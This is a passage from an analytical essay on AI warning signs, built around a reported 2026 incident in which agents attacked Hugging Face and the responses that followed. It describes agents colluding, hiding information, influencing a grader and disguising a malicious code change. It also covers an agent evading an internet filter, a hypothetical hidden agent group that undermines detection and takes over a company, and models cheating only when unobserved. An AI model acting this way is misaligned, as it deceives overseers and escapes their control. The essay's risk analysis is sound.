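Cotra also makes a testable prediction that, within about six months of August 2026, the best agents will probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden group inside an AI company. Such a group might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gradually gain control of how the company develops AI. Each stage depends on people failing to notice the one before, so her argument is a much stronger reason to look for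 such groups than to expect a takeover.

A commenter on Cotra's essay suggests a less alarming explanation, that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task and found that communicating, hiding information and influencing the marker all helped. This fits most of what METR reports. It makes a long-term plot less likely, because an agent that cares only about its present task has no reason to wait years for an opportunity. But such an agent can still do harm, as Bostrom's AI with the electrodes does in trying to complete its task, and the agents attacked Hugging Face whatever they ultimately cared about.

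The evidence has gaps. METR's staff had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents that took part were instances of that model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule out lies or subtler falsification. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as American transport accident investigators.

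### What would tell the readings apart

A clumsy attempt to deceive human investigators would be the most useful evidence to find. If concealment develops gradually, models should try to hide things from people, and fail, before they can do it well. The Hugging Face agents came close to this when one of them attached a harmless description to a malicious change in the company's code. But a sustained attempt to mislead the people responsible for the agents would be a much better precedent for the feared kind of deception. If models become clearly good enough to deceive their developers and nobody has found such an attempt, the pessimistic reading becomes more plausible.

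Researchers don't have to wait for an incident. They could give older and newer models the same opportunity to cheat, and vary only how likely it seems that someone will find out. Suppose the results looked like this:

| | Cheats when people seem to be checking | Cheats when nobody seems to be checking |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 20% |
| Newer model | 1% | 20% |

A company that tested only under obvious supervision would report a twentyfold improvement, even though the newer model would be just as willing to cheat and much better at judging when to do it. If the rate of cheating fell equally with and without supervision, that would be good evidence of real improvement. But a capable model may recognise that the unsupervised condition is also a test. Records of ordinary work are therefore better evidence, provided that the model can't tell which records people will check.

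Another useful measurement is how long misbehaviour goes on before anyone discovers it, and how they do so. If monitoring catches misbehaviour sooner in newer models, milder incidents are giving people more time to respond. If people discover incidents later and mostly by accident, a fall in the number of incidents would offer little reassurance.

The history of a model's training could show whether the behaviour developed gradually. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether they can trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A company that saves copies of a model during training could test each copy in the same situation. A slow rise in misbehaviour across copies would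 support the view that dangerous behaviour develops gradually, while a sudden change between two copies would show that even the developer might get little warning.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover these questions. METR also had no access to the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Although that may have been a sensible precaution, it meant the investigators could read what the agents had done but couldn't test what else they would have been willing to do.

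## Whether warnings are recognised and acted on

People who know the facts of the Hugging Face attack still disagree about how worrying it was. In 2017 Yudkowsky predicted that there might be signs of danger from AI, perhaps many, but that each would remain open to dispute and none would settle that it was time to act. If he is right, milder incidents could come early enough to act on and still do little good.

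### Smoke in a waiting room

Yudkowsky starts from a well-known experiment in social psychology. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill in a questionnaire in a small room while smoke came in through a vent. The researchers waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
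|---|---|
| One student | 18 of 24 times (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 times (10%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 times (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance that nobody in the group reported it would have been 0.25³, or less than 2 per cent. Yet five of the eight groups did not report it. Only ten students sat with the actors, but the difference between how often they and the lone students reported the smoke is unlikely to be due to chance.

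Yudkowsky argues that people fail to act because they don't want to look frightened of something harmless. Each person tries to seem calm while watching the others, who seem calm for the same reason. A fire alarm makes it easier to act by creating *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows about the alarm, knows that the others know, and so on. He points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people find it easier to act on the alarm, and he concludes that embarrassment holds them back more than doubt.

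Yudkowsky expects that nothing will serve the same purpose for AI. Leading researchers had said they would be persuaded that human-level AI was close only if they saw how to build it with existing tools, found that their work no longer felt difficult, or met a system whose intelligence still impressed them. He objects that these things will happen only when the AI is nearly finished.

He also offers a test for people who think that a 50 per cent chance of such AI within some number of years is too uncertain to act on. He asks them to imagine that everyone on Earth accepts the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would then feel quite different, he says, the estimate was not what made them hesitate. But worldwide agreement would also be good evidence that the estimate was right, so even a person who felt no embarrassment about acting might reasonably become more willing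 to act.

### Whether people need an alarm

Grace (2021) replied in *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck* that alarms don't reliably have this effect even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily when someone in a vest told them to go. Grace suspects that people leave a university dormitory during an alarm largely because they would get in trouble with the university police if they stayed. On this account, people leave because an authority has decided in advance what they must do.

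She also questions whether embarrassment explains the original result. The students who stayed said they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two took it for a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley thought that other people's calm had led the students to see the smoke as harmless. Fear of looking foolish also does not easily explain an earlier experiment of theirs, in which people reacted less to an emergency when others knew about it, even though the others could not see their reactions.

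The two explanations call for different remedies. Someone who is secretly afraid needs a respectable excuse to leave, but better evidence is needed to persuade someone who believes that the smoke is steam. The debate about AI probably includes both kinds of people, and an event that makes concern respectable would help only those who are already secretly afraid.

Grace thinks that people normally respond to possible dangers gradually, by reacting to one another. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, a second sniffs and frowns, and a third gets up to look. If one person leaves the building, the next can follow more easily. She lists ozone loss and early recombinant DNA experiments as cases in which concern spread from a few people without any single alarm. She therefore advises people to correct for the pressure to seem calm, rather than assume that nobody will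 act until it is too late.

Her description fits how opinion about AI has changed better than Yudkowsky's does. He expected that saying human-level AI was close would remain embarrassing until almost the end. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of their own technology (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all*, 2026). No single event had made such talk respectable. However, Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end, so we can't say he was wrong without knowing how much time is left.

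Grace's account also doesn't settle whether people would respond quickly enough. People who gradually share their worries may reach the right conclusion too late. Those who smell smoke in a building usually have an exit a minute away, but responding to a technological danger may take much longer.

### Whether "warning shot" means anything

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people use the name only for events that have already persuaded them. People who say they will take the danger seriously once there has been a warning shot have therefore not said what would change their minds.

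Gwern's example is Sydney, the personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023. It threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Since it could do neither, people shared the threats as jokes and set them to music, while Microsoft patched the behaviour as a bug. Gwern expects any early attempt at deception to look equally amateurish, like a small child coldly threatening an adult. Adults can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has comparable experience of how AI systems turn out.

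People can also draw opposite lessons from a near miss. Some see the times when Cold War commanders almost launched nuclear weapons as proof of how dangerous the period was, while others see them as proof that the safeguards worked, since no war followed. Gwern adds that major industrial accidents usually follow smaller faults that people got used to because nothing bad happened straight away.

The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who doesn't define a warning shot, but people can avoid it by writing down beforehand what would count as one. Rohin Shah roughly did this in 2020 with his levels of warning. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face reached his level for harm comparable to a crime, whether or not anyone found it alarming. His categories were broad, but someone who had accepted them in 2020 could not easily dismiss the attack.

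Near misses are also easier to interpret when people ask what prevented the disaster. A near miss is reassuring if the barrier that held would have stopped a much stronger attacker, but it offers little reassurance if the attacker was clumsy or had no interest in doing more. The Hugging Face attack is mostly the second kind, because the agents hardly tried to hide from people.

### Ozone and COVID-19

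Governments acted on a theoretical warning about the ozone layer. In 1974, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these chemicals, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Grace notes that the US National Academy of Sciences found strong scientific support for the hypothesis in 1976, and that national bans followed. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

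In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The theory that CFCs destroy ozone had correctly identified the danger, but it had led people to expect a slow, modest decline across the world. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFC production by half before the end of the century.

The hole probably helped to bring about the treaty, but it wasn't the only cause. Governments had signed a framework agreement on protecting the ozone layer two months before the discovery was published, and when they met in Montreal, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. Some countries had already acted on the theory alone, but only to limit CFCs in spray cans, where substitutes were cheap, and other uses kept growing. A binding worldwide limit came 13 years after the theory, and only after the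 damage was visible.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as a case where warnings did not lead to action. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they write that biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks, and especially about *gain-of-function* research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. If the pandemic killed 15 million people, a 1 per cent chance that such research caused it amounts to 150,000 expected deaths. They add that few researchers do this work, so a ban would have caused little disruption. In August 2025 they found that the research was still largely unrestricted worldwide.

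Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research. An executive order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials had written a new policy. This weakens the claim that the pandemic had no effect on the rules. But the order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and it did not ban privately funded work or work in other countries.

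Governments probably did more about CFCs than about laboratory experiments because the cause of the harm was clearer. Cost can't explain the difference, since banning a few experiments would have been cheaper than replacing an industrial chemical. Within a few years of the ozone hole's discovery, measurements had tied it to chlorine from CFCs, while the origin of COVID-19 remained uncertain and became the subject of a political quarrel. Grace describes how a concern can become associated with one side, which makes it embarrassing for the other side to share. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this has made the laboratory problem harder to solve than it was before the pandemic.

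As in the ozone case, investigators of the 2026 AI incidents could identify the cause, because they could read what the agents had done and why. But limiting AI development would cost far more than giving up spray cans, and the companies that would have to accept the limits were competing with one another.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI adds in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

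Some of the August restrictions might have come even without the attack. On 7 August OpenAI had said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. It stopped internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

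Anthropic responded after disclosing that its own models had broken into three organisations. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI went further and paused all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that involved tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. The Associated Press instead connects the pause to incidents earlier in the summer, in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training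 only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company held back a product because of a test result, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company, which is what a useful leading indicator should make possible. The summer's incidents may have made OpenAI more willing to act on such a result, although outsiders cannot tell whether it would have released the same model a year earlier.

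### What governments did

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The promise about evaluators was not entirely new, since METR's staff had been working inside Anthropic since August.

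President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). On the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The summer's incidents probably contributed to the accord, which came soon after them and addresses some of the weaknesses they exposed, though it also spared the companies a law.

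Most of the binding rules originated before the attack. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to register from November 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared in April, three months before the attack. California had passed a similar law in 2025. A Federal Trade Commission inquiry became public in late September but began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

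| Response | When | Did the incidents cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training | August 2026 | Largely, but Astra's hacking ability was another reason |
| Anthropic pauses outside hacking tests and riskier training | August 2026 | Apparently, after its own models' break-ins |
| OpenAI pauses most work on its best models | September 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Perhaps indirectly, since the stated reason was its own tests |
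| Companies promise to host outside evaluators | September 2026 | Partly, since METR was already inside Anthropic |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Probably in part |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Begun by July 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Final by April 2026 | No |

The incidents had their clearest effects inside the companies, which could stop a training run the same day. Legislatures take much longer, so the lack of a new law by the autumn is weak evidence of what they will eventually do. Without one, the first measures depended on companies' willingness to restrain themselves.

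### Whether people shrugged

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described humanity's response to the warning signs so far as "a collective shrug". They expected this to get worse as people grew used to the signs, until AI systems trying a little harder to escape would no longer be news. In 2026, however, companies gave up weeks of training and delayed a product in a very competitive market, which counts against the strong form of this claim.

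If the Press Trust of India is right about the trigger, OpenAI also became more sensitive to such incidents over time. Its first pause, after its agents broke into another company in July, covered only part of its training. In September, it stopped nearly all work on its best models after an agent asked a chatbot a question. If OpenAI had been getting used to these incidents, it would have taken a more serious one to prompt the larger pause. The Associated Press reports that the larger pause followed intrusions on government sites, which would be weaker evidence of growing sensitivity.

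In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky also predicted that an institution careless enough to ignore an obvious danger will mishandle the next warning, and the year's events partly tested this prediction. His example is a country that protects every bank account with an unencrypted nine-digit number. A leak of a hundred million such numbers won't make its officials competent, because competent officials would never have used the system. He and Soares contrast such institutions with NASA, whose engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes of the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967. Six of the seven later Moon-landing missions succeeded.

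OpenAI's record lies between these cases. METR had reported in May that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start operating without people's knowledge, but the attack still happened. After the August pauses, OpenAI restarted its largest run, and the agent got past the internet filter 23 days later. The repairs may not have worked, or better monitoring may have been catching smaller problems. Either way, OpenAI had not found a cause it could remove, whereas NASA had.

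The pauses also did little to change the industry's direction. METR's November assessment found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. Most of the work behind that finding predates Amodei's essay, so the finding can't show that his appeal failed. But Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, the same months in which it paused some of its riskier work and its chief executive called for restraint. The company responded to the incidents mainly by trying to control its agents better, while continuing to make them more capable.

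That may be the right lesson from these incidents, since the failures were mostly in containment, but not if the pessimists are right that better-behaved models may only be better at choosing when to misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that people can respond forcefully to a shock but act against the wrong target. They point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. Similarly, the response to an AI disaster will depend heavily on which plans people have ready.

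So the record weakens the claim that people ignore warnings, but supports a narrower worry that they respond with measures that are quick to adopt and easy to reverse. The response to ozone depletion also began that way, with a ban on spray cans, and most people count it as a success, but it helped that the danger grew slowly. The ban came four years after the theory, and the treaty nine years after that. METR recently estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing tenfold a year. If that continued, the length would increase ten-thousandfold in the first four years.

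## What to infer from the absence of warnings, and when to act

If governments take roughly as long to limit AI as they took to limit CFCs, they will have to decide while warnings are still few or disputed. The less likely a dangerous technology is to give warnings, the less their absence should reassure governments. If a dog usually sleeps through visits, a quiet night is little evidence that no stranger came.

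Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can give the chance that a technology is dangerous when there has been no warning. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and that the 900 safe ones never cause a false alarm. If half of the dangerous ones give a warning, the other 50 give none, and neither do the 900 safe ones. A technology that has given no warning then has a 50 in 950 chance of being dangerous, or about 5%.

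| How often dangerous technologies warn | Chance of danger before | Chance of danger after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 10% |
| Half the time | 10% | 5.3% |
| 90% of the time | 10% | 1.1% |

So two people can start from the same 10 per cent, agree that nothing has gone wrong, and still give estimates of the remaining danger that differ by a factor of nine. Neither has reasoned badly. Their estimates differ because they disagree about how dangerous technologies behave, and the absence of trouble so far isn't enough to settle that disagreement.

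Most people would probably expect some dangers to be sudden and others gradual. Suppose 30 of the 100 dangerous technologies are sudden and never show warning signs, while the other 70 show them 90 per cent of the time. The technologies without warning signs are then the 30 sudden dangers, 7 of the gradual ones and the 900 safe ones. Among these, the chance of danger falls to 37 in 937, or about 3.9 per cent, but sudden dangers make up 30 of the 37, or about 81 per cent. The chance of a sudden danger rises slightly, from 3 to 3.2 per cent, because the absence of warnings rules out most of the gradual dangers. That absence is therefore a reason to worry less overall and to spend a larger share of the remaining effort on sudden dangers.

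How strongly the absence of warnings suggests safety depends on how likely a dangerous technology was to have given one by now. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it has a 90 per cent chance of giving a warning eventually, but only a fifth of such warnings come this early. A dangerous technology would then have an 18 per cent chance of having given a warning so far, and the absence of one lowers the probability of danger only from 10 to about 8.4 per cent. The lack of AI disasters was similarly weak evidence of safety in 2015, because the systems of the time could do so little.

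The same reasoning applies to tests that find nothing. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that failing to find risks does not imply that the risks are low. Testers often miss faults, particularly if they have limited access or resources.

The starting estimate matters too. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an Astral Codex Ten post, describes how people sometimes get it wrong by arguing that AI will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. The post accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of this. Complete uncertainty doesn't justify either a low or a high estimate.

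### When a warning is ambiguous

By late 2026 there had been AI incidents that could be read as warnings, but people disagreed about what they meant. By Bayes' rule, even an inconclusive warning is evidence of danger if it is more likely when the technology is dangerous than when it is safe.

Suppose an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would happen 90 per cent of the time if the danger were gradual, and 20 per cent of the time, through ordinary carelessness, if the danger were sudden or the technology were safe.

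| | Before | If no incident occurs | If an incident occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 95.9% | 72.3% |
| Gradual danger | 7% | 0.9% | 25.3% |
| Sudden danger | 3% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

The incident raises the estimated total danger from 10 to about 28 per cent. Someone who thinks that even a safe technology would produce such an incident 60 per cent of the time should raise the estimate only to 13 per cent. Much of the argument over the attack is about how likely a safe technology is to produce such an incident. People could estimate this better by checking how often other new technologies that turned out to be manageable had similarly severe incidents in their early years.

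The table also shows that a gradualist who would have found a quiet year reassuring has to find an incident worrying, because the two possible revisions must average out to the original 10 per cent. Such a gradualist can't dismiss every incident as a minor early problem. Similarly, a catastrophist who says that silence means nothing, since the real danger would come suddenly, can't treat the incidents as strong support for that view. In the example, they make a sudden danger slightly less likely.

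Several similar incidents are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both broke into real organisations during tests that failed to contain them. If one cause explains both cases, the second adds little evidence, and anyone who treats each new incident as independent evidence will soon become far too confident.

### When acting now beats waiting

Robin Hanson told AI Impacts that people should let most problems show themselves in a substantial form before dealing with them, and that the case for early work on AI depends on arguments that AI is an exception. A simple comparison shows what would make it one. Suppose that preparation costs the same and works equally well whether people start now or after a warning, and let

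- *p* be the probability of danger
- *L* be the loss if the danger is real and nobody prepares
- *r* be the share of the risk that preparation removes
- *C* be the cost of preparation
- *q* be the chance that a dangerous case gives a warning that comes in time and that people heed
- *W* be the chance of any warning, true or false.

Someone who acts now pays *C* for certain and avoids an expected loss of *p*·*r*·*L*. Someone who waits pays only if a warning comes, which costs *C*·*W* on average, but avoids an expected loss of only *p*·*q*·*r*·*L*. Acting now is therefore better if

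*p*·*r*·*L*·(1 − *q*) > *C*·(1 − *W*)

The left side is the protection that people lose by waiting, and the right side is the money they save.

Suppose *p* is 0.05, *r* is 0.2 and *W* is 0.1. If *q* is 0.8, acting now is worth up to about 0.22 per cent of the loss. If *q* is 0.2, it is worth up to about 0.89 per cent, four times as much. For a loss of $10 trillion, that is the difference between $22 billion and $89 billion. (Preparation must also be better than never preparing at all, which in this example means that it must cost less than 1 per cent of the loss.)

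*q* is the chance that a warning comes, multiplied by the chance that it comes early enough and the chance that people act on it. If these are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, *q* is only about 0.22, so a person can firmly expect gradual warnings and still have a low *q*. Much of the case for acting early can therefore rest on slow institutions rather than sudden jumps.

*q* also differs from one measure to another, because some measures need much more lead time. A company can stop a training run the same day, so it can wait for a sign of trouble. A treaty or a new field of research takes years. Paul Christiano's slow takeoff would give the public perhaps two years of clear economic warning, which is too short for a measure that takes five. It makes sense to start the slow measures first and keep the quick ones ready.

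### Better knowledge later, and harm from acting early

The condition assumes that early and late preparation work equally well, which favours acting now. People will probably know more later, as Hanson stresses. Early measures can also do harm, as Leo Szilard's search of the elements might have done by revealing fission to Germany before the war. To allow for such differences, let *r* stand for what early preparation achieves and *r′* for what later preparation achieves. The condition becomes

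*p*·*L*·(*r* − *q*·*r′*) > *C*·(1 − *W*)

The table shows the highest cost at which acting now still beats waiting, as a share of the loss.

| | If *q* is 0.8 | If *q* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late preparation each remove 20% of the risk | 0.22% | 0.89% |
| Late preparation is better informed and removes 30% | Waiting is always better | 0.78% |
| Early preparation has harmful side effects and removes only 5% on balance | Waiting is always better | 0.06% |

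The chance to learn more is a decisive reason to wait if timely warnings are likely, but it hardly matters if they are unlikely, because people will rarely get to use what they have learned. The harmful side effects of acting early are a strong reason to wait in both cases. So the best objection to an early measure is usually that it would make things worse, and people who propose one should have to answer that objection in detail.

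Waiting doesn't produce knowledge by itself. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls learned by calculation, before any atomic explosion, that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium. Early research of this kind costs little and improves later preparation.

A third option is to pay for better warnings. In the example, for someone who intended to wait, raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 would be worth up to 0.6 per cent of the loss, provided it didn't also produce more false alarms. Monitoring, outside access to AI companies and agreed plans for responding raise *q*. The system Hanson suggests for tracking how close AI is would also raise it, and both sides have reason to support that system.

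### Tiny probabilities

The left side of the condition grows with the loss, so a large enough loss seems to justify any cost, however unlikely the danger. Suppose extinction would prevent the lives of 10 quadrillion future people. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then amounts to an expected loss of 10 million lives, and a measure that removed a fifth of that chance would seem to save 2 million. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. The draft about superbombs can lead readers to reason similarly.

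One answer is that nobody can estimate a one-in-a-billion chance of such an event, or say whether a given measure would make it more or less likely, so *r* could as easily be negative. The calculation is less precise than it looks, because its result depends on guesses about quantities too small for anyone to know.

The case for preparing for AI also does not have to depend on tiny probabilities. Isidor Rabi's answer to Fermi was about a ten per cent chance. In the example with *q* at 0.2, even if the probability of danger is 0.5 per cent instead of 5, it is still worth spending about $9 billion to guard against a $10 trillion loss. Redoing the calculation with a loss of familiar size, such as that of a severe pandemic, is a useful check. If a measure is worthwhile only when one counts quadrillions of future people, the objection to it has force.

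The 5 per cent may itself be a guess, which is a good reason to test a proposal with several probabilities, but not to treat the probability as zero. For cheap measures, the conclusion often won't change across those values.

### The risks of precaution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that precaution has risks of its own. He criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. Taken literally, he said, the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and slow approval of new drugs protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. The principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

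Precautions against AI could carry large risks of their own. A delay might postpone medical treatments, and strict controls might leave a few companies or governments in charge of a very powerful technology. The rule that people should always stop when in doubt fails because it overlooks these risks. A decision to act early should instead weigh the harm that the measures could prevent against the harm that they could cause.

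A defender of precaution can add that people can usually lift an unnecessary restriction but can't undo an extinction. Sunstein himself accepts special caution against catastrophes. But a restriction may be harder to lift than it looks, since the agencies and companies that benefit from it will defend it. These points are a reason to prefer measures that are easy to reverse or would be useful anyway, such as the defences against misuse that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

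### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between these mistakes the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

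Part of the dilemma comes from gaps in science. Developers can't always predict how a new model will behave, and it often behaves differently in use than in tests. Another part comes from secrecy, since companies keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests to themselves. Secrecy is much easier to fix. Legislators can require companies to report incidents and test results before deciding whether AI is dangerous, and the reports improve the evidence for later decisions. California and the European Union have begun to require some of this reporting.

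Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe, but accept that early measures are more likely to backfire. They therefore work now on risks that foreseeable improvements in AI could create, and defer more speculative risks until it is clearer how the relevant abilities would arise. Because they think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, they also prefer safeguards that developers could add quickly to existing methods.

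Their plan depends on the assumption that AI's abilities will not leap ahead as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress may still be very fast in calendar time, in which case they expect AI to speed up safety research as well. They acknowledge that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very probably have missed a major problem. For the risks they defer, they are in effect betting that *q* is high.

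One of the deferred risks, *goal drift*, already deserves another look. This is the possibility that an AI's aims change as it learns on the job. Shah and colleagues set it aside partly because AI was still poor at picking up new skills from a few examples. They cited ARC-AGI, a test designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and advised developers to keep watching this ability. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, have since risen steeply. Such a change should prompt a review, though it doesn't show that the aims of AI systems drift.

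### If-then commitments

Companies have tried to escape the dilemma by deciding in advance which evidence will trigger which response. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon, the company would tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated policies of this general kind in 2025. If a model reaches OpenAI's highest level of ability, "critical", the company promises to halt further development until the safeguards meet a specified standard.

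Agreeing on a response in advance is attractive because the company pays most of the cost only if the threshold is reached. The agreement should also make the company more likely to heed the warning.

An if-then commitment works only if a test shows that the threshold has been reached before the harm occurs and the safeguards are ready by then. It offers no protection against a danger nobody has written a threshold for, and a model that recognises the test may hide the ability. Tests may also be too infrequent. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company decided in October 2024 to allow up to six months of improvements between full assessments, instead of three, because the shorter interval left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. At the pace METR recently estimated, the length of tasks AI can complete roughly triples in six months.

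A safety margin can make up for infrequent tests, much as Los Alamos came to require slow, measured steps towards criticality. An early version of Anthropic's policy specified a sixfold margin, but a later revision dropped it because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. That uncertainty seems a better reason to make the margin larger than to leave it unspecified.

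In 2025 several developers, including Anthropic, added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had reached a threshold. This rule is safer because it requires a company to take precautions even when it doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. It also produces more false alarms, and it works only as long as the company is willing to accept them.

Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well these policies work. Outsiders have rarely checked whether companies comply, and the policies seldom state an acceptable level of risk in numbers, as is done in aviation and nuclear power.

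### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act,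 but the evidence was too uncertain to convince them, though it did make Anthropic itself cautious.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives another reason for the change. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to meet its own recommendations for the industry regardless of what its competitors do. It now promises a delay only in certain situations involving "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

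| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models clearly have strong safety measures | To delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
| Competitors are close behind and less careful | No specific promise to delay |

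The last situation is probably the most dangerous, and it is the one where a promise would matter most. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other cases too, and by July its policy said it would "strongly consider" doing so, which is much weaker than a commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company has basically given up hard barriers to releasing models and will rely on arguments that it itself finds reasonable.

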